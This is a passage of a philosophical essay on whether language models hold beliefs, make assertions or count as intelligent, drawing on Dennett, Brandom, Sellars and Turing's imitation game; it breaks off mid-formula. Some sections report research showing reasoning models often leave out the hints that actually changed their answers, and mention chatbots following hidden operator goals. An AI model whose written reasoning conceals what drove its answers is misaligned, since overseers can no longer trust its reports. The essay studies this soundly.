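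Mistaken predictions would be just as informative. After an accident involving an Uber self-driving car, some people were surprised to learn that the car "didn't know pedestrians could jaywalk". They had apparently credited it with a human driver's common sense. An experiment could test how many such failures it takes before people stop predicting a car's behavior from what they think it knows and start asking what its designers programmed it to do.

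### Asking a machine for its reasons

None of these studies measured whether people treat a machine as answerable. Participants chose "trying to cheat" as an explanation of what iCub did. That might sound like an accusation, but nobody asked them whether iCub should apologise or return the cards.

Research on trust gives only limited evidence of whether people expect machines to give reasons for what they say. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing experience to a language model from attributing intelligence to it, and examines how these attributions affect trust. In Global Dialogues, 56.6 per cent of people said they trusted AI chatbots, while only 34.6 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice because it is usually right may be trusting it as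 passengers trust a departure board, without expecting it to defend what it says.

Papagni and Koeszegi note that people typically ask for an explanation when they can't make sense of what an artificial agent has done. They may want a justification, as the traveller did from the travel program, or they may be looking for a fault. An engineer who asks a program why it recommended the 9.10 may only want to know which timetable it is using.

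To separate these two responses, experimenters could tell all participants that a travel program is right nine times out of ten, then have it give everyone the same advice, with a good reason for some and a bad one for others. Participants who treat the program only as a reliable instrument have little cause to dispute the bad reason, while those who treat it as answerable for its reasons should object and expect it to withdraw or defend the reason.

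Even a participant who objects to what the program says might be no more sincere than a driver pleading with a cold engine. A better sign would be how participants respond when the program disputes something they have said. Suppose a participant insists that the 9.40 catches the connection, and the program points out that she is reading the Sunday timetable on a Monday. If she checks the date and takes back her claim, she is treating the program's reply as a reason against her own view.

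## Language models judged by both accounts

A travel program that can tell a passenger she is reading the wrong day's timetable is probably a chatbot, and most chatbots now run on a large language model. The model assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next in a text. The chatbot adds one of the likely words and repeats the process until it has a whole reply. Developers first adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts existing text well. Then people or other AI systems rate its replies, and the developers adjust the weights again to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely.

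This description includes no beliefs about trains or reasons for catching one. Some philosophers conclude that chatbots have neither, while others think the description just leaves them out.

### Convenient shorthand and literal belief

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns against using words such as "knows" and "believes" too readily for language models. Shanahan does not object to the intentional stance as shorthand. He thinks it is harmless to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. But people do ask chatbots to get things right next time, and researchers have found that models solve some problems better when told to "think step by step".

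Shanahan imagines Alice asking Bob, and then a question-answering system called BOT, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could check a map if she doubted him. BOT's language model has only continued some text. It gives an answer because somebody has put a sample conversation before Alice's question, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Alice may casually say that BOT knew about Burundi, but Shanahan denies that it really did. A model does not know a fact just because it can predict "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", and he thinks the same is true of predicting "Burundi".

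Shanahan considers the bare model and the whole chatbot separately. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model believes something, and he compares it to an encyclopedia. A whole chatbot could in principle have beliefs, but BOT does not, because it cannot check what it prints against the world or against what other speakers say. This objection is weaker for a chatbot that looks up the current timetable before it answers, and Shanahan leaves room for such cases. By asking whether a system "really" believes something, he means only whether we would still use the word if we knew more about the system.

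Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we should use the word "understands" literally. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for the capital of France. They then argue that mental states come in networks, so a system with some must have many others, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of an obvious fallacy. The sceptic shows that a chatbot predicts the next word and concludes that it is just a word predictor. But a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic adds that word prediction explains everything the chatbot does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the chatbot understands them, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he set out to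 prove.

A sceptic can say that word prediction explains every word a chatbot prints and, without denying that it understands anything, ask what we gain by saying that it does. Dennett's story about the Martians gives an answer. They could explain every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and still miss what the different ways of placing an order have in common. But the story supports ascribing beliefs to a chatbot only if doing so reveals a similar pattern in its replies, and the fact that it answers questions isn't enough to establish that.

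Cappelen and Dever also deny that a chatbot's mistakes show it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is right, but mistakes still matter to an observer taking the intentional stance. If a chatbot sometimes invents book titles, she can allow for that when she predicts its replies. But if its mistakes followed no pattern and affected most of its replies, she could no longer predict them by ascribing beliefs to it.

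In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin compares three views of ascribing mental states to language models. On the "mindless machines" view, these ascriptions are false and we shouldn't make them. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are also false but can be useful, like a reader's thoughts about what a character in a novel wants. Shevlin develops a third view, on which language models may be "minimal cognitive agents" with something like beliefs and desires. He sets aside consciousness and the more demanding theories of aboutness, so he does not try to answer people who think beliefs require consciousness.

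Shevlin argues against the mindless machines view using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. We can describe what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, or how its physical parts carry out the procedure. A shop till still adds up prices after an engineer has explained its circuits. Shevlin accepts that some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on how a system works inside. He thinks belief and desire are "shallow" and depend much less on inner workings. Block's lookup machine suggests that they are not entirely shallow, since many people would stop crediting it with beliefs about trains once they learned that it had stored every conversation in advance.

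Shevlin has two objections to the roleplay view. First, developers design many chatbots to seem human, which makes it hard for users to keep treating their thoughts as fiction. Second, roleplay normally requires someone to play the role. An actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs of his own, such as where the stage ends, so calling a chatbot's beliefs roleplay raises the question of who the actor is. A defender could compare the chatbot to a character in a novel instead, but a novel has an author who chose the words.

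On Shevlin's view, belief comes in degrees along several dimensions. These might include how well a state fits with a system's other states, how long it lasts and how much of the system's conduct it affects. If a chatbot learns Sunday's timetable but forgets it when the conversation ends, that state might rate high on consistency and low on duration. Dennett ranked thermostats and people on a single scale, which would hide this difference.

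### Looking inside and looking at behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' internal states represent the world and, separately, whether the models are disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires best explain.

Their main evidence of representation comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of sixty-four squares. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or describing the board, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained a second program, a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. When the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data,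 the model still did equally well in those games, so it can't just have memorised the games it was trained on.

A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. Similarly, the wear on a driver's seat carries information about how far the car has travelled, but the car does not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require that a model's internal states affect what it does, and they cite experiments in which changing those states changed the output. They conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world.

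They don't think this is enough for belief. In a passage they quote, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone who desires something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true, and someone who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if that belief were true. The Othello model shows why a system can represent something without having the desires we might expect. It tends to make legal moves, but that gives us no reason to think it wants to win. An opponent who tried to predict it by looking for the best move, as she would with a chess computer, might do very badly even though the model keeps track of the board.

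Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of goals in experiments by Mei and colleagues, who had chatbots play games such as the ultimatum game. In that game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither player gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the receiver. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change in this way, but it tended to ask for less as the receiver if it had already played the proposer.

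Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to reason about other players, but the results are hard to interpret. ChatGPT-3 might have learned that low offers risk a refusal, it might have come to care more about fairness, or the earlier round might simply have added generous words to the text it was continuing. These explanations lead to different predictions for a game in which the receiver must accept any offer. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call the evidence about action "not decisive". They find it more striking that in newer systems a language model plans a task of many steps and carries it out with a web browser or a code editor. When such a system meets an obstacle, an observer can see whether it finds another way to the same end.

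Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a mental state is a belief only if its owner could change it in response to strong evidence against it. A chatbot's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it can learn from the text of a conversation, and that people forget things too. But someone who forgets Sunday's notice may be unsure of the time afterwards, while a chatbot that has lost the conversation may go straight back to the old timetable. To predict such a chatbot, the station clerk has to ascribe to it a belief in the new timetable for the rest of today's conversation and in the old one for tomorrow's.

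### Usefulness as evidence of agency

Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts usefully and in detail. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He therefore treats the stance's usefulness as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists came to believe in atoms because they needed them to explain their results, but nobody thinks that being useful to physicists makes something an atom. On this view, an observer can find the stance useful and still be wrong, as with the radio-controlled body that seemed to want tea.

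List applies this approach to free will, which he thinks requires three things. The system must be an agent that acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. Judges already draw roughly this distinction when they hold a man responsible for a planned crime but not for harm he does while sleepwalking, and they never ask whether he could have broken the laws of nature. List does not think a computer's mechanical parts rule out free will, since people are made of mechanical parts too.

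List also denies that free will requires an indeterministic algorithm or unpredictable behaviour. Chatbots often pick at random among the most likely next words, so the same question can produce different answers, but this randomness doesn't amount to choosing between trains. A chatbot would come closer to meeting his conditions if its answer depended on what it represented about the trains and on some goal it had. List does not claim that any current system meets them. He notes that Martela (2025) goes further and attributes "functional free will" to agents built on language models.

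### Which facts would decide

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to explain them. Its answers can still vary. If it recommends the cheapest train to a student and the fastest to a woman late for a meeting, an observer can ascribe to it the single goal of suiting each traveller. But if it recommends whichever train the traveller mentions first, that goal does not explain its advice. The best test is therefore to change some details that would matter to an agent with the supposed goal and some that would not, and see which changes affect the answers.

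Whoever sets up the chatbot can also give it hidden instructions, such as to send people past the station's shops. The chatbot may then pursue a different goal just as consistently. An observer should ascribe that goal to the chatbot with those instructions and not expect another chatbot on the same model to share it.

The intentional stance must also do better than other ways of predicting the chatbot. Nobody can work through all the weights by hand, so the more practical rival is the rough idea that a chatbot prints whatever usually comes next. The two methods often agree, because a sensible answer usually follows a sensible question. They differ when a question resembles a famous one but has a different answer. An old riddle is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and the answer is that they weigh the same. If somebody asks instead about a pound of feathers and two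 pounds of lead, an observer who goes by familiar text may expect the chatbot to reply "They weigh the same", while one who treats it as rational will expect it to choose the lead.

One riddle would prove little, but an experimenter could write several hundred such questions, record both predictions in advance, and compare how well each method compresses the replies. The result might well differ by subject, and a chatbot could turn out to have beliefs, in Dennett's sense, about trains but nothing as definite about riddles.

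### Matching inferences without making claims

A chatbot that gives the right answer about the lead may still not have claimed anything. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, supports and extends an article which argues that language models remain outside the space of reasons. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What a claim means depends on norms of inference, which people maintain by treating one another as committed and entitled.
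2. To understand a claim, a speaker must therefore respond to the norms and undertake commitments, not just produce sentences that fit them.
3. Training gives a language model only the statistical patterns of text, which its output then reproduces.
4. So a language model can match our inferences without understanding or claiming anything.

The third step relies on Brandom's distinction between behaving regularly and following a rule. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and withdraw claims when prompted. He considers this a simulation of assertion, because the chatbot is not bound by anything it prints.

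Sambrotta (2023) had made a similar case in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*. He grants that, in a sense, computers draw conclusions and detect contradictions, but thinks this only shows what they are disposed to do. His title adapts Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. Sambrotta takes the remark to show that following a rule does not consist in having any particular inner representation. If so, the board the probe found inside the Othello model can't show that the model follows the rules of Othello.

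But the same point weakens the later argument. If a speaker's inner workings do not settle whether she follows a rule, a language model's statistical workings do not settle whether it does. A child does not fall outside Sellars's space of reasons just because a scientist can explain her training without mentioning norms. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's theory but reaches the opposite conclusion from Sambrotta. He argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. In his view, this depends on whether a system can give reasons and ask others for theirs.

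Sambrotta can reply that a child learns to speak from people who correct her and hold her answerable, while a language model only learns which words are likely. He admits that developers also use human ratings, but says that these fall short of a child's training. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Sellars's parent thinks that her son ought to call red things "red", so she praises him when he does. A rater does something similar when she thinks that a chatbot ought to give correct train times and marks it down for giving wrong ones. In both cases, only the trainer needs to have the rule in mind. A clearer difference is that the child later starts to criticise her parents' claims and her own without prompting.

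Sambrotta also argues in the 2023 paper that we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. This matters if holding someone responsible means making him suffer for what he did. But Brandom's penalties can be changes of status, such as losing the right to attend a festival. When the station clerk stops passing on a program's advice, the program loses its standing as a source whether or not it minds. So Brandom's account of claims doesn't seem to require that a speaker be able to suffer, although resentment and blame may require it.

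This raises the question of whether anything could understand language without feeling anything. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to use concepts and give reasons. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites recent proposals that separate the two, including Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Brandom's theory makes this separation easier because it explains understanding by commitments and inferences, without referring to sensations. McDowell would find it harder to accept, since he thinks that seeing a green tie is itself a reason to call it green. A text-only chatbot can't see the tie, but neither can a blind man, who can still learn its colour from the shopkeeper and reason about what would go with it.

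People usually explain language models by the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) explore Brandom's theory as an alternative foundation, partly because it does not start from relations between words and things. Even a good fit would not show that the models make claims, because the theory could describe the contents of their sentences correctly without settling who, if anyone, is committed to them.

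### Whose claim it is

When scientific papers began to name chatbots as authors, the journal *Nature* and two organisations of editors opposed the practice on the grounds that a chatbot can't take responsibility for what it writes. Sambrotta points out that they seem to accept that a chatbot can make a scientific contribution. If Brandom is right, their position is unstable, because nobody can make a claim without taking responsibility for it.

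One solution is to attribute the claim to somebody else. If a railway company runs the travel program and promises to honour its advice, we can treat the company as having told the traveller that the 9.40 misses the connection. This works less well for a general chatbot that answers a question about Burundi, because nobody at the company behind it has seen the answer or agreed to defend it. Sambrotta rejects the proposal for a similar reason.

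Mallory points out in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that, according to widely accepted theories, a chatbot's output should be meaningless because the chatbot does not intend to communicate anything. Yet it can be more rational to trust a chatbot than a person. The fictionalist solution is that users pretend someone is talking to them and learn real facts by doing so, just as people can pretend that Italy is a boot to explain where a town is. This explains how a chatbot's answer can be useful without being a claim. It fits less well when a user demands that the chatbot correct a mistake, because she then seems to have stopped pretending.

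Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find neither of these proposals satisfactory. They note that children begin to make assertions gradually, and argue for a category of "proto-assertion" that also includes the output of chatbots. Sambrotta objects that a child has a partial grasp of our norms, whereas a chatbot responds only to statistical ones. He calls its outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without their commitments. But a chatbot that withdraws its advice after being told about Sunday's timetable, and then changes its other advice to match, behaves much more like the child than like a recorded announcement. To show that the chatbot lacks even a partial grasp, Sambrotta would need to say what more the child does at that stage.

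The philosophical paper *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents the choice as a dilemma. Responsibility for what a chatbot prints appears to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* addresses a more practical debate. A model may refer to a particular train and still print false or inconsistent statements about it, so Poibeau focuses on assertion, commitment and accountability rather than on whether a model's words refer to anything.

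Keeping track of a chatbot's commitments is also difficult because it can talk to thousands of people at once. It might tell one traveller that the 9.40 catches the connection and tell another that it doesn't. If we treat each conversation as a separate speaker, each can be consistent, but neither lasts long enough to be held to anything the next day. If we treat the chatbot as one speaker, it contradicts itself constantly and usually can't find out that it has. We would have a better reason to treat it as one speaker if its operator gave it a shared record of its claims and made it check that record.

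### One answer under challenge

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tried keeping score on a chatbot. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. In a short answer, it opposed a ban and recommended regulation. Muhammad identified four commitments in the answer: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give genuine comfort, they also carry risks, and regulation addresses those risks better than a ban.

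He then challenged the answer twice, first asking Claude to reconsider it in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns and said they strengthened the case for regulation, but it still opposed a ban, comparing AI companions to social media, gaming and dating apps. Muhammad thinks Claude needed to explain why exploiting lonely people called only for regulation and not a ban. He adds that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies manipulate their users.

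In his other challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies showed AI companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with what it had said and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it kept writing "if the data showed" and never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. He concludes that Claude described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view without clearly revising its own.

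This seems too harsh. Muhammad had made up the studies for the test, so a careful person would also have answered with an "if". Such studies also wouldn't rule out that AI companions give some people genuine comfort, just as drinking comforts some people and also harms them. Muhammad takes the claim about comfort to suggest that companions do some users more good than harm, but they could do that and still make most users worse off. Claude needed to give up its confidence that regulation was enough, and it partly did.

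Muhammad admits that the test is narrow and the standard is strict. One conversation with one model can't show how often chatbots revise their claims, even on the same question, since a second attempt might have produced a plain withdrawal. He also had no human answers to compare with Claude's. A better test would use a fact the chatbot can check, such as a new timetable, and repeat the conversation many times. The tester would then ask about journeys that nobody had mentioned, to see whether the correction had changed the advice that depended on it.

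### Stated reasons and what produced the answer

A chatbot may give a good reason for its advice even though something else led it to give that advice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and R1's in 39 per cent.

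Both models date from early 2025, so later ones may score quite differently. The method also detects only influences the researchers planted. Still, it compares what a model writes with what changed its answer, which Muhammad could not do by reading one conversation.

People's stated reasons can also fail to match what influenced their choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. So an occasional mismatch can't show that a speaker has no beliefs or gives no reasons, because it would show the same about the shoppers.

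For Dennett's observer, a mismatch mainly affects which beliefs and desires she should ascribe. Following a professor's opinion is rational, so she can predict the model's answers by supposing that it trusts professors. She should give less weight to its written reasoning, which she now knows often leaves out important influences on its answers. This is a loss, because observers rely on speech to ascribe very specific beliefs and desires to people. But the intentional stance does not require a system to describe itself correctly, and it applies even to a chess computer, which can't describe itself at all.

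For Brandom, a claim can be in good standing even if the reason that supports it did not produce it. A student may copy the answer to a sum from her neighbour and then write out a correct proof, which her teacher can accept. Similarly, if the travel program's stated reason is that the 9.40 misses the connection, and it does, the traveller has a good reason to take the 9.10, whatever caused the program to give that reason. The difference between the stated reason and the cause of the advice becomes a problem when he shows that the reason is false. If that reason never affected the advice, the program may keep recommending the 9.10 and produce a new reason each time he refutes one, so he couldn't change its advice by arguing against the reasons it gives.

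McDowell's reading of Sellars makes the mismatch more serious, because he thinks we explain a person's belief by her reasons for it. If the passenger at the departure board had guessed the platform and mentioned the board only afterwards, the board would not explain her belief. In much the same way, if a model switches to answer A because of the professor and then writes an unrelated argument for A, that argument is not the model's reason for the answer, even if it is sound.

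Sellars also suggests how a speaker could learn to report their own thoughts more accurately. In his story, Jones applauds Dick's reports only when Dick's behaviour supports them. Someone who rates a chatbot's explanation usually sees only the text, so she may reward a convincing explanation even if it is inaccurate. Researchers who plant a hint can more easily do what Jones did, because they have evidence of what changed the answer and can reward the model for mentioning the hint.

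## Turing on intelligence as a concept that depends on our response

The station clerk can work out what the travel program "believes" about the 9.40 without deciding whether to call the program intelligent. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought that such a decision depends partly on the person making it. He wrote in a 1948 report that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself (quoted in the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*).

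Turing added that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict what it does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. One person may therefore call a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said similarly that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop regarding what it does as thinking and see it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

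This may not contradict Dennett's view, which ties belief to successful prediction, because Turing seems to have meant predictions that rely on the rules in a machine's program. Dennett's observer can expect a chess computer to give checkmate without knowing any of the rules in its program. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020), Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine may know very little about what is going on inside it and still predict its behaviour to some extent.

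Turing's remarks are about when people regard something as intelligent, which does not necessarily determine when it is intelligent. Similarly, a doctor's training affects their estimate of a patient's age but not the age itself. Proudfoot gets from these remarks to a view of intelligence itself by relying on the test that Turing went on to describe.

### The imitation game

Turing's first version of the test was a game of chess involving three men. A and C are rather poor players, and B operates a "paper machine" by following a written program with pencil and paper. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which one he was playing, and said he had tried a less ideal form of the experiment himself.

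Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, ask why A has to be a poor player. They point to evidence that weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves, while stronger players recognise familiar positions. A poor player therefore thinks more like the machine, and they take the game to show that people can approximate machines as well as the reverse. A simpler explanation is that the paper machine played only "a not very bad game", so if A had been a master, C could have told A from the machine by counting his own losses.

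Turing published the famous version of his test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead her. Then a computer takes the man's part, and the interrogator, who may ask about anything, has to identify the computer. Turing compared how often interrogators go wrong in the two games. If they misidentify the man in 30 games out of 100, a computer does well when they misidentify it at least as often.

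Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether some imaginable computer would do well in the imitation game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* gives three accounts of why he thought he could do this. On the behaviourist account, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive account, success in the game is evidence that the machine reproduces whatever matters in a thinking brain. On Proudfoot's account, a machine thinks if we respond to it in the game as a thinker.

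Proudfoot rejects the inductive account because of an exchange in the 1952 discussion. Turing's colleague Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. According to her, Turing agreed.

### A formula modelled on colour

Proudfoot uses colour as a model. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. This makes "red" a response-dependent concept, one whose correct application depends partly on how suitable observers respond. "Beautiful" and "good" may be response-dependent too. People can still be wrong about colour on such a theory. The tie seller in Sellars's story, for example, wrongly called a blue tie green because he was looking at it under electric light.

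Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, applies the model to computers. Her formula amounts to this:

> A computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game played in the actual world.

The criterion uses "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the test. A machine could reason well and still be very bad at passing for a human being.

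The words "appears intelligent to" separate the formula from behaviourism. A behaviourist would treat the interrogator only as an instrument for detecting whether the machine answers sensibly, and a bad one, since she may be gullible or the programmer may have been lucky. Proudfoot argues that a behaviourist could have just set the machine some problems, and would have had no reason to include a human contestant or make the machine deceive anybody. On Proudfoot's reading, the experiment measures the interrogator's response. A machine's behaviour does not by itself make it intelligent, just as the light an apple reflects does not by itself make the apple red if redness also depends on how the apple looks to people.

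The odd design may have a historical explanation. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson first raised the idea of a gender test, and Turing made the test a conversation partly as a concession to his opponents. If so, the design reveals less about his view of intelligence than Proudfoot supposes.

Proudfoot's formula and behaviourism can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose a chatbot convinces average interrogators for ten years, then stops convincing them because they have got used to its tricks. Its behaviour has not changed, so a behaviourist has to say it is as intelligent as before. On Proudfoot's formula, the verdict depends on which decade's interrogators count as average.

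"Unrestricted" means the interrogator may raise almost any subject. A chess program that did well in the 1948 game would be recognizable as a machine as soon as she asked it about the weather.

An "average" interrogator is one who is not an expert on machines. Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not include such experts. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests that he thought experts were biased against machines, and describes how people tend to decide, once a machine can do a task, that it never needed intelligence. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought.

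The comparison with colour is weakest when the judges are experts. A physicist who knows exactly why tomatoes reflect red light still sees them as red, so a theory of colour needn't exclude physicists. But if Turing was right about donkey-work, a machine may stop appearing intelligent to anyone who learns how it works. If a test requires judges who lack this knowledge, the intelligence they see may be an illusion. Proudfoot might do better to compare intelligence with humour. Someone who has spent a week analysing a joke may no longer laugh at it, and we don't conclude that it was never funny. She would then need a reason to think that the expert's knowledge of the machine dulls his response rather than corrects it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also notes that any response-dependent account has difficulty selecting a normal observer.

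The clause about the actual world prevents Block's lookup machine from being a counterexample to the formula. Block concedes that nobody could build the machine, so it can't take part in a game in the actual world. Newman raised a similar point in the 1952 discussion, when he said he could easily write a routine that would find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. But the clause doesn't explain what would be wrong with calling Block's machine intelligent if somebody could build it.

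Sellars's argument about "looks green" also applies to "appears intelligent". An interrogator can't judge that a machine appears intelligent unless she already has the concept of intelligence, so nobody could learn the concept from the formula. Proudfoot leaves open whether a formula of this kind should reduce intelligence to something else. If it shouldn't, the formula can be true and informative without being a definition.

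### Prejudice, parrots and public opinion

Turing titled the closing part of his 1948 report "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and critics disagree with Proudfoot about what he meant by "emotional". Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against prejudice, so we should guard against emotional judgements of intelligence rather than build a test on them. In her 2022 article, Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word in three ways. Besides calling intelligence an emotional concept, he called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning that argument could not answer them, and he described the rewards and punishments that train a machine as emotional communication. Neither of these other uses shows that an emotional concept is a prejudiced one.

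She also finds support in what Turing wrote about free will. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not originate anything. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this proved nothing when the surprise came only from his own careless calculations. But if a machine that had learned from examples did something interesting that its teacher had not expected, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Here too he answers a question about a machine by describing how an observer responds, and he excludes responses that result from carelessness. This makes Proudfoot's reading more plausible, although a remark about what he was "inclined to say" is not a theory.

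Bernardo Gonçalves objects that judgements of this kind are subjective and useless to science. He argues that engineers would do best to build machines that simply deceive people, and that the test would reward "mechanical parrots". Proudfoot answers that a judgement can be objective in the sense of being free from personal bias, and that the game removes much of that bias. It hides the machine, so interrogators cannot mark it down for its looks. It also includes a human, so an interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see one in both contestants. In the early Loebner contests, in which interrogators talked to people and chatbots, they preferred mistaking a person for a machine to the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person.

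Proudfoot sees no reason to think that a program built only to deceive would do better than other machines. She published this answer in November 2022 and had in mind programs that gave canned replies to keywords. Her answer is less reassuring about a chatbot that developers have trained on people's ratings. If our response is part of what intelligence is, this training may make the chatbot more intelligent. Otherwise, it may only make the chatbot seem more intelligent.

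### Appearances that deceive

Michael Wheeler criticises Proudfoot's reading in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020). As Proudfoot reports his objection, he thinks she assumes one particular version of response-dependence.

Colour shows why the choice of version matters. On one version, looking red makes a tomato red. If everyone's eyes changed overnight and tomatoes looked green from then on, they would be green. On another, the way things look only helps us pick out a property of their surfaces. Tomatoes would keep that property after the change, so they would still be red and everyone would be seeing them wrongly.

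On the first version, a machine that appears intelligent to the right people in the right conditions is intelligent, because nothing more is required. On the second, it might appear intelligent without having the property that usually produces that appearance. Proudfoot's own writings contain some support for both versions. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, she says that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent. But in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), she stresses that a thing's own qualities also help to make it intelligent, and takes this to suggest that Turing thought intelligence was real. In 2022 she left both her reply to Wheeler and the question of whether intelligence is real to a later paper.

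In the imitation game, the machine has to pass for a human, so deception is hard to avoid. Normal conditions for judging a colour don't usually include somebody trying to fool the observer. An interrogator who picks the machine as the human has also made a mistake, and it seems odd to treat her mistake as the mark of a thinking machine.

One possible answer is that the interrogator may be wrong that she is talking to a person but right that she is talking to something intelligent. Similarly, the neighbours of a spy who passes for a native are wrong about where he was born but right that he speaks their language fluently, since he could not have fooled them otherwise. This answer works only if the interrogator was convinced for the right reason. If the machine convinced her with spelling mistakes and slow typing, she has learned nothing about its intelligence. Proudfoot accepts that the machine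 must disguise its speed and accuracy at arithmetic, so some of what convinces the interrogator will always be unrelated to its intelligence.

### Intelligence as a capacity

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence without reference to an observer. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Philosophy of AI* (2025) calls this a classical definition, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examines whether it could serve as a definition that applies to everything.

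Legg and Hutter turn the sentence into a formula. An agent, π, takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, responds to each action with a new observation and a new reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. A game, a maze or an examination can all be environments in this sense. The agent's score in one environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. Its universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its scores in all computable environments:

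Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

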